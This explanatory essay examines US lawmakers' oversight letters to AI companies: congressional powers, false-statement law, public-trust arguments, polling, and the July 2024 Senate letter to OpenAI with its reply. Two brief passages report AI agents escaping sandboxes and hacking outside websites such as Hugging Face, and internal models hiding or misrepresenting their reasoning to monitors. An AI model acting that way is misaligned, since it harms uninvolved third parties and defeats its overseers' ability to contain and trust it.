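# Public trust in AI companies' governance, safety testing and cybersecurity as a concern of lawmakers

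## How legislators question a private company

Since 2024, members of the US Congress and some British parliamentarians have written to artificial intelligence companies to ask how they test and secure their products, who controls the companies, and what happens to employees who raise concerns. Most of these questions come in oversight letters, in which one or more legislators request information or documents. The letters usually contain numbered questions and a deadline, and the senders usually publish them. An oversight letter is the weakest tool a legislature has, but any member can send one without permission.

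Legislators send their questions mostly to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They repeatedly question OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, especially before release. This safety testing might check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether it deceives the people it works for. Testers often confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The company reports the results and the known risks in a model card or system card. It also writes a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards (OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework). Cybersecurity matters because anyone who copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model,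 has the model. Because the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and decides most of what the public reads about them, legislators often ask about third-party assessment, in which an outside body examines a company's models, records or practices.

Legislators can also compare the companies' conduct with their past promises. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), listed the main ones as new security testing, treating model weights as core intellectual property, and publishing "transparency reports" on each system's capabilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures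 Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments carried no legal penalties. Some called for outside scrutiny, but they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). They also applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, though every later frontier model has met that condition.

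### From news report to reply

Legislators normally write to a company because of information that someone else has gathered. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their aides, lists constituents, officials (including whistleblowers), auditors, interest groups and the press as the usual sources of an inquiry. Letters to AI companies tend to follow a news report, an employee's disclosure or the company's own account of an incident.

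Aides in a member's office or on a committee's staff then draft the letter. The Congressional Research Service advises them to work out what information exists and who holds it before choosing a method, because a phone call or a public document is sometimes enough. A long list of signatures, or signatures from both parties, shows the company how many lawmakers might act on a bad answer. The lead signatory's position matters more, because a committee chair has powers that other members lack.

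When legislators number the questions in a letter, anyone can compare the reply with the letter and see which questions the company skipped. Legislators ask for facts and documents, and sometimes for a commitment, such as giving outside testers access before the company's next release. If the company agrees, they can later check whether it kept the commitment.

House Democrats wrote to AI companies on August 10, 2026, and asked for replies within two weeks, a deadline with no legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, counted 23 numbered questions, and 29 signatories on the letter to OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, who led the effort, published the letters the same day. Much of an oversight letter's effect comes from publication, which puts the questions on record for regulators, reporters and the company's own staff, whether or not the company replies.

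The company can answer in full, answer only the questions it chooses, offer a private briefing, send documents it has already published, or stay silent. Neither side has to publish the reply. Dissatisfied members can write again, introduce a bill, release a staff report, or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate.

### The steps above a letter

Committee chairs, rather than individual members, control most of the stronger tools, and the chairs come from the majority party. The table follows the rules that the Congressional Research Service describes for the 2025–2026 Congress.

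| Step | Who controls it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member, alone or with others | No legal consequence |
| Staff briefing | Any office can ask; the company decides | No legal consequence |
| Official hearing | Committees and subcommittees, in practice their chairs | A witness can decline an invitation |
| Deposition (private testimony under oath) | In the House, chairs of standing committees other than Rules; in the Senate, certain committees | The committee needs a subpoena to compel attendance |
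| Subpoena | In the House, most full committee chairs alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member; in the Senate, only the chairs of Homeland Security and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can act without the ranking member's consent | Contempt proceedings |
| Contempt | The committee, then normally the full chamber, then a prosecutor or court | A fine or jail, or a court order to comply |

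A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, normally cannot issue one alone. In the House, minority members can insist on calling some of their own witnesses at a hearing, but only the majority can schedule one. A statute lets small groups of members on two oversight committees demand information without a subpoena, but only from executive agencies, not from companies. The rules of both chambers give subcommittees subpoena power, but House committees mostly delegate it to the full committee chair, so a subcommittee chair will usually need that chair's agreement. Individual senators can also gain leverage by delaying other business.

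Most inquiries never use the measures near the bottom of the table. The Congressional Research Service calls staff contacts and voluntary cooperation the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Committees prefer them because they are quicker.

A subpoena adds access to the records themselves. The Congressional Research Service reprints one that a House subcommittee sent to the Teamsters union in 1998. It makes more than twenty numbered demands for records such as minutes, audit reports, ledgers and tax returns, and its definition of "document" includes drafts, diaries and email. The union had to hand over any requested records it found later, and to deliver one set to the majority's staff and another to the minority's. With a subpoena like this one, investigators can compare the account a company gives in reply to a letter with what its employees wrote at the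 time.

Enforcement is slow. A company generally cannot ask a court to block a subpoena in advance; it has to refuse, risk contempt and raise its objections then. Criminal contempt is a misdemeanor with up to a year in prison. A prosecution requires a committee report and, by long practice, a vote of the full House or Senate. The case then goes to a federal prosecutor, and the Justice Department claims discretion to drop it. Even a conviction may not produce the documents, so a civil suit is a better way to get them, because a judge can order compliance. The Senate has a statute for such suits, and in the 2023–2024 Congress it approved a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. The House has no equivalent statute and relies on court decisions. Either chamber can in theory arrest and detain a witness itself, but neither appears to have done so since the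 1930s.

The full chamber can also decline to support a committee's contempt vote. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused footage from a CBS documentary, *The Selling of the Pentagon*. The network's president, Frank Stanton, refused on free-speech grounds. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 to 13, but the House sent the matter back to committee and Stanton did not have to hand over the footage. Still, a subpoena is in some ways easier to enforce against a company than against a government official, because the hardest disputes involve officials whom a president has told not to cooperate, and an AI company cannot invoke executive privilege.

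### What Congress may demand

Legislators don't need legal authority to write to a company. The limits on congressional inquiry matter when a committee tries to compel an answer, and the Supreme Court set most of those limits in three cases.

*McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) grew out of the Teapot Dome scandal over government oil leases. A Senate committee investigating the Attorney General wanted testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court sided with the brother, reasoning that the senators were effectively putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the power to legislate includes the power to inquire and to enforce the inquiry, and that it was enough that Congress could legislate on the subject. The justices also explained that Congress cannot rely on requests alone because "information which is volunteered is not always accurate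 or complete," a weakness that also applies to answers to oversight letters.

In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction and set clearer limits on congressional investigations. Congress may study existing laws and laws it might need, but it has no general power to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure, and it is not a law enforcement or trial agency. A witness can be punished for refusing to answer only if investigators made clear how the question related to the subject of the inquiry.

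In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to apply a stricter test when congressional committees seek a president's personal papers. The Congressional Research Service reads that test as tailored to presidential records, so it may not help a company. A company might get more from a passing remark in the opinion that people under subpoena have long been understood to keep common-law as well as constitutional privileges. The best known common-law privilege is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. Committees have historically treated honoring it as optional, and the Court's remark does not bind them. A company whose outside lawyers had investigated an incident would still have good reason to claim the privilege.

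Congress could plainly legislate on how a company tests a model or guards its weights, so a challenge to the whole inquiry would probably fail. A company has a better chance if it objects that specific questions fall outside the committee's jurisdiction, because a committee can compel answers only within it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court threw out a contempt conviction because the committee had exceeded its authority. Objections to the breadth of a demand have been less successful. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Court upheld a demand for all of an organization's records, correspondence and memoranda.

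### When a false answer is a crime

If a company tells a legislator that outsiders tested a model before release when it knows they did not, it may have committed a crime, but that depends heavily on who asked the question.

Two federal statutes matter most when a company answers legislators' questions. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the government faces up to five years in prison. Unlike perjury, this offense does not require the statement to be made under oath. Section 1505 punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional inquiry.

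Congress deliberately limited Section 1001's coverage of statements made to it. In 1995 the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that the section did not cover statements to courts, and most lower courts inferred that it no longer covered statements to Congress either. Lawmakers restored the coverage a year later, but some feared that the threat of prosecution would stop people from giving Congress information. Under the compromise described in *Lying to Congress* (Wallace 1998), the section covers only administrative matters, such as payment claims, and any "investigation or review" that is conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress and follows the chamber's rules. Representative Bill McCollum, who proposed the limit, told the House that a chairman would ordinarily initiate such a review and that the phrase did not cover "routine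 fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff."

On that reading, a false reply to a senator writing alone is not a crime under section 1001. A prosecutor's best counterargument is that the statute's word "office" covers a senator's office, which in ordinary speech is an office of Congress. A 2020 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, in the case of a congressional aide, gives this argument slight support. According to Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020), the judges treated the Office of Congressional Ethics as an "office" under section 1001, but it was not a committee, so section 1505 did not protect its inquiry. However, that office existed to investigate, unlike a senator's personal staff, and McCollum mentioned personal staff explicitly. His speech does not bind a court, but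 a prosecutor seems unlikely to build a case on the word "office."

If a committee chair asks the same question in the course of a committee investigation, a false answer falls under both statutes, even if it is given in writing. In *U.S. v. Poindexter* (1992), the D.C. Circuit threw out an obstruction charge that rested partly on false and misleading letters to House committees about aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. The court found that the word "corruptly" gave too little warning that the law covered a person's own lies. In the same 1996 act, Congress defined "corruptly" to include making a false or misleading statement oneself and withholding or concealing information. The obstruction statute also covers subcommittee investigations. In *United States of America v. David Rainey*, the Fifth Circuit reinstated an obstruction charge against a BP executive over what he had told a House subcommittee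 about the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. His trial ended without a conviction.

A ranking member's letter probably gets no more protection than any other member's, though the case is doubtful. Ranking members have a committee title and committee staff, but they cannot normally open a committee investigation alone, and McCollum treats the chairman's initiative as the usual sign of one. A good share of letters to AI companies come from ranking members, since minority members with no other tool have good reason to write them.

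Even in a committee investigation, the risk of prosecution for lying is modest. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Holland & Knight's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* describes prosecutions for lying to Congress as rare. The larger difference between a committee's inquiry and a lone member's questions may be in what a company can safely leave out. Corruptly withholding information from a committee's inquiry can be obstruction, but a company can truthfully answer only six of a lone member's twelve questions without violating either the false-statement or the obstruction statute.

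### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) draws a distinction, now standard in political science, between two ways Congress finds out that something is wrong. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself samples what agencies are doing, for example in annual budget hearings, to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then responds to their complaints. Fire alarms take less of Congress's time and effort because other people do the watching, and a legislature that waits for complaints is not necessarily neglecting its job.

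Nearly all letters from legislators to AI companies are responses to alarms. The analogy fits these companies less well in one respect. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, where Congress had built much of the alarm system itself, through public records, formal procedures and, in time, inspectors general with a duty to report. The federal government has built far less for AI companies, so the alarm depends on a journalist obtaining a document, an employee deciding to talk, or the company disclosing its own failure. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids an employee or former employee to criticize the company, can cut off one of these sources, and legislators who hear of no problems cannot tell whether any exist.

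Oversight also depends on someone responding. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that the procedures that constrain agencies sometimes fail unless individual legislators step in afterwards, but that scholars knew much less about legislators' decisions to do so than about the procedures. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observed that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, and often do so in response to alarms. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch far more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had counted. They argued that oversight serves as both a symbol and a signal. A public letter can serve as both by showing voters that a member cares about AI and warning a company that legislation may follow, even if the reply contains nothing new.

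This research concerns agencies, so it offers little evidence on whether companies answer letters or change what they do in response. The Congressional Research Service reports that many voluntary requests to agencies succeed at least in part, but it also notes that agencies have much to lose, since Congress sets their budgets and powers and the Senate confirms their leaders. An AI company doesn't depend on Congress for any of these. Its reasons to answer are its reputation, any government contracts it has, and the laws Congress may still pass.

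## Why lawmakers treat company conduct as a matter of public trust

Legislators who ask a private company about its test results or its contracts with staff have to explain why the answers matter to anyone outside the company, and they usually appeal to public trust. In July 2024, for example, five senators told OpenAI that the public needs to be able to trust the safety and security of its systems. But "trust" can mean two things here, and one meaning supports oversight much better than the other.

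### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a company, and trustworthiness is whether the company deserves it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls having more trust "a stupid aim." She wants people to place more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. O'Neill thinks that before trusting someone, we should ask whether that person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

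An AI company could be good at finding dangerous capabilities in its models but bad at guarding their weights. It could be honest about both and still fail to keep its promises. So it makes sense for legislators to ask separately about testing, security and the treatment of employees.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." In daily life people inquire by asking questions and seeing whether others do as they said. They can also avoid what they distrust, as when someone who doubts the tap water buys bottled water. But nobody can opt out of a public harm. A person who has never used ChatGPT can still suffer if someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. That person has no practical way to question OpenAI, but a legislator does.

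O'Neill's argument gives less support to the oversight letter as a method. She doubts that publishing more information builds trust, because people who know that their words will become public "may massage the truth." A company that expects a senator to publish its reply has an incentive to do the same. She prefers that institutions account for themselves to independent people with the time and experience to assess the evidence. A trained examiner fits that description better than a senator's office does.

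### The lawmakers' argument

Lawmakers rarely set out their reasoning in full, but their letters and statements suggest an argument like this:

1. The public bears much of the risk if an AI system fails or someone misuses it.
2. The public cannot inspect the systems.
3. Few binding rules apply, so the public has to rely on what the companies say.
4. The government itself buys these systems and depends on them.
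5. Some of what the companies say has proved unreliable.

Therefore, legislators should check the companies' conduct on the public's behalf.

The claim about risk is the easiest to defend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), AI agents from leading companies escaped their sandboxes in 2026 and hacked into outside websites. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. The victims had not chosen to take part in safety tests. But people also bear risks from cars and food, and legislators seldom ask whether the public can trust a carmaker's internal governance, since they have safety standards and inspectors instead. The claim about risk therefore gives the argument little support without the claims about inspection and rules.

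Insiders can inspect AI models far more closely than anyone else can. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers had no technical solution, though some insiders expected to find one. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

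The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" might be a small share of a large workforce, but the companies did not dispute the account in the replies that Mills quoted. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Customers could not have discovered these problems by using the companies' products, because the models were unreleased. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would leave outsiders with even less to examine.

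The claim that few binding rules apply was more accurate in 2023 than it is now, because California and the European Union have begun to require some disclosures. It still largely holds at the US federal level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, evaluates some companies' models, but it began as a clearinghouse to which companies submitted models voluntarily.

Where there are no rules, a company's promises matter more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves a commitment. Someone who simply counts on a friend to bring lunch is not betrayed if the friend comes without it, but the friend owes an apology if the two had agreed on it. By this standard, the public can hold AI companies to the voluntary commitments they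 made to the White House in 2023.

A company's statement can be wrong without being dishonest. If a company believes its sandbox is secure and an agent gets out, the company has shown poor competence or overconfidence. O'Neill treats only deliberate deception as the real enemy of trust, and she explicitly excludes people who honestly take on tasks beyond their ability. Most of the 2026 hacking incidents look like failures of competence, but they still give legislators a reason to check what companies say. Outside testers can catch honest mistakes, whereas deterring a company from lying about its tests may require the threat of a penalty.

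### The government as a customer

On March 25, 2026, six Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner of Virginia, wrote to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI about military uses of their models. The senators argued that American companies earn "enduring public trust" when people associate their products with effective, ethical and lawful national security work (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This implies that a company can also lose public trust because of how the government uses its product.

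The letters followed a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which had asked for a written restriction on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or bulk surveillance of Americans. The department refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The senators said the law reserves that label for adversaries who might sabotage a system. The companies that received the letters had reportedly agreed in principle to supply models for "any lawful use."

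The senators asked nine questions and gave the companies nine days to answer. They asked which models the department had, whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal action without human oversight, and what legally enforceable protections the contracts contained. They also asked whether company staff with security clearances could warn executives without clearances about possible misuse, and whether the contract limited the company's freedom to notify Congress. Reporters and most employees cannot raise an alarm about classified work, so whether legislators ever hear of a problem may depend on what the company and its cleared staff are allowed to disclose.

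Procurement strengthens the case for oversight because it involves public money and public power, and because a government customer can write conditions into its contracts. But it also makes it harder to say what a trustworthy company is. The senators asked when a company would go along with unlawful uses, and whether its usage policy let it impede or second-guess military decisions. They evidently thought a supplier that would agree to anything was a problem, and that one able to overrule an elected government might be too.

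Writing to the suppliers was also an indirect way to reach the Defense Department, and the senators probably chose it because Democrats were in the minority. They wrote that the ultimate responsibility for binding safeguards "rests with Congress," and asked the companies to provide safeguards in the meantime.

### What the polls measure

Lawmakers often cite the public's widespread concern about AI, but most pollsters ask about the technology rather than the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted on September 24–28, 2026. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and the rest mostly thought the pace was about right. A person can answer "too fast" for reasons unrelated to safety testing. A Minnesota truck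 driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

The "too fast" result holds up when the wording changes. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded almost the same share, 63%, although 16% of respondents said they were not sure.

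*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, limits its comparison to five surveys with randomly recruited samples. The table shows the surveys' results, with some figures from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

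| Survey (2026) | US adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
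| Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

None of these questions mentions governance, testing or security, and the trends suggest that the answers don't depend much on how companies behave. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise came before most of the events that legislators have written letters about. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, although the attack on Hugging Face happened in between. Lawmakers therefore read too much into general worry about AI when they cite it as evidence that people distrust how companies run their tests.

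Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. It found that 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. This is the most direct measure available, but it groups all the companies together and doesn't specify what people would be trusting their leaders to do. O'Neill thinks polls of this kind are poor guides because they miss the distinctions people make in practice. The results also don't show that AI executives are unusually distrusted, since Americans might say much the same of bankers.

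The same survey found 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," with 9% opposed. The question is better than most because pollsters often leave out a policy's drawbacks. Yet many Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and they may not see a slowdown as a drawback. The question also didn't specify who would set the standards or do the testing. On another question, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival." That wording is easy to agree with, and 35% were only somewhat concerned.

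Other survey questions measure trust in businesses generally or in AI's answers. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, just 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" includes banks, shops and employers as well as the companies that build models. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) measured confidence in chatbots' answers with a question about how often people can trust information generated by AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans thought neither businesses nor the government were doing enough about AI.

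The pessimism is also far from universal. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

### Concern in both parties

In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

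Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree, though, about how serious the danger is. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

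Some conservatives, like Democrats, have argued that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. In May 2026, more than 60 people affiliated with President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged the White House to require government review of the most powerful models before release. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote in a letter organized by the group Humans First (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). They compared frontier AI to nuclear materials and aircraft. The signatories were activists and former officials who did not speak for the Republican Party, but Republican legislators have also acted. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI in 2024 about its employees' freedom to report risks, and Senator Josh Hawley joined a Democrat in proposing federal testing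 of advanced models.

The politicians who responded to the Axios report were mostly Democrats. Mills (2026) collected their statements the next day in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Mark Kelly, who had signed the March letters on military AI, called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now." Senator Brian Schatz, who led the July 2024 letter to OpenAI, said it was indefensible to put the matter off until next year. Senator Chris Van Hollen said that Congress must step up, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Their proposals went well beyond asking companies for information. Kelly's call for independent examiners is the closest to what O'Neill recommends, while Sanders's pause would apply even to trustworthy companies.

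### Objections

Letters and statements like these may serve the sender more than the public. The political scientist Matt Levendusky said in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* that Annenberg's results offer "real potential rewards to either party," but those rewards may be small. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A politician looking for votes could probably find a better subject. A question asked for publicity can still be a good question, and whether senders follow up on unanswered questions is a better sign of their motives.

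A more serious objection is that legislators should write binding rules instead of worrying about trust. Warner's group and Schatz have more or less conceded this. But rules don't remove the need for trust because, as O'Neill points out, every system of checks depends on checkers who may not be trustworthy themselves. Americans have doubts about the checkers too. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could do a good job of handling AI. Under binding rules, though, the public would be trusting an inspector with access to the systems and less to gain than the company from selling them.

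President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and he has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. This objection has some force against a long pause or a slow approval process, but much less against a letter, which takes a company some staff time to answer. Questions about security can help American firms stay ahead, since a rival could save the cost of developing a model by stealing its weights. Ortutay and Sanders reported that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. These figures are evidence of the public's priorities and can't settle how much American firms would lose by moving more slowly.

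AI companies may benefit from alarm about their models. By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their own models dangerous and asking for regulation and independent testing, while investors awaited stock market listings. Analysts and former government evaluators told ABC News that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

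The companies' warnings can be true even if they are self-serving. The companies' stake in the outcome is a good reason not to let them write the rules, and to seek evidence from people who don't share that stake. The employees who spoke to Axios are only partly independent because they work for the companies, but some of them feared that their own executives would put profits before safety. Legislators who suspect that the warnings are marketing have as much reason to want outside examiners as those who believe them.

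## The July 2024 Senate letter to OpenAI

On July 22, 2024, five US senators sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twelve numbered questions and asked for answers by August 13. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the group, which included three other Democrats (Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner) and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with them. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, but all five signed simply as senators.

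In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published, the senators named five things the public should be able to trust: OpenAI's governance, its tests of its models, its treatment of employees, its faithfulness to its mission and promises, and its defenses against hackers. They added that OpenAI was working with defense and national security agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, so weaknesses at OpenAI could also make the government vulnerable.

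### The news reports behind the letter

In their footnotes, the senators cite articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post, Vox, Fortune and Politico, and pages on the OpenAI and White House websites.

One allegation concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On July 12, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) added that company leaders had kept to the May date despite employees' concerns about the timetable, and that the haste undermined the safety pledge OpenAI had made to the White House a year earlier.

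A week may be enough to test a model that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #76*, thought OpenAI's choices were reasonable in practice because GPT-4o was not a big leap over GPT-4. But Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety promises, had compared the testing with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and concluded that the company broke its own rules without admitting it. Mowshowitz objected that a company making an exception to its safety rules has to be very clear about it. That seems right even if the exception did no harm, because outsiders who learn of one unannounced exception can't know how many others there were.

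The New York Times reported on July 4, 2024, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an online discussion among employees. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

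That reasoning suits an AI company less well than an ordinary one. An ordinary company's customers mainly need to know if someone has their personal data, but a foreign government would be more interested in an AI company's research than in its customer list. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but because they kept the matter private, nobody outside the company could check.

The remaining reports were about how OpenAI had made departing employees sign contracts under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company, and how in May 2024 it had broken up the team responsible for controlling future, more powerful AI.

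### Twelve questions and one reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, almost two weeks early. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* quotes his assurance that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process." Kwon described OpenAI's policies in general terms instead of answering the questions one by one, and Mowshowitz then worked out which questions the description answered. The table draws on Mowshowitz's list and groups the questions by subject.

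| Subject | What the senators asked | What Kwon offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 1. Will OpenAI honor its promise of 20 percent of computing resources for safety research, and how? | Yes, without steps or figures | Partly answered |
| Promises | 12. How will it meet its White House commitments? (documents requested) | Praise for the commitments, nothing on how OpenAI would meet them | Unanswered |
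| Employees | 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless the agreement binds both sides | Answered |
| Employees | 3. Will it remove other penalties for speaking out, such as exclusion from share sales? | A promise not to cancel vested shares, nothing on sales | Partly answered |
| Employees | 4. How can employees raise concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | An anonymous "integrity line," nothing on past concerns | Partly answered |
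| Employees | 6. Does it follow the non-retaliation rules it sets for its suppliers? | No direct answer | Unanswered |
| Cybersecurity | 5. How does it prevent theft of models and research? | Restricted access and technical controls, in general terms | Partly answered |
| Testing | 7. Can independent experts test systems before release? | Yes | Answered |
| Testing and governance | 8. Will independent experts take part in testing and in governance? | Yes | Answered |
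| Testing | 9. Will US agencies get the next foundation model before release? | No commitment | Unanswered |
| After release | 10. How does it monitor released models, and what misuse has it seen? | Some malicious accounts it had shut down | Partly answered |
| After release | 11. Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | Nothing | Unanswered |

By this count, Kwon answered three questions, partly answered five and left four unanswered. The count is slightly favorable to him, since Mowshowitz treated question 3 as unanswered.

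Some of the vagueness is understandable, because publishing a full description of a company's defenses against theft would help thieves. But secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI could not say whether it follows the rules it sets for its own suppliers. Mowshowitz himself noted that senators can make unreasonable requests and that a company may decline them. He also gave OpenAI credit for holding back a voice-cloning tool and the video generator Sora, at least partly for safety reasons. On security, Kwon could point to the addition of Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

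It also does not explain why OpenAI did not say whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, a yes-or-no question. Mowshowitz thought the answer was plainly yes, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had said publicly that he warned the board about weak security. Stein-Perlman considered this one of the three most important questions, along with those about share sales and government access to the next model. OpenAI did not clearly answer any of the three.

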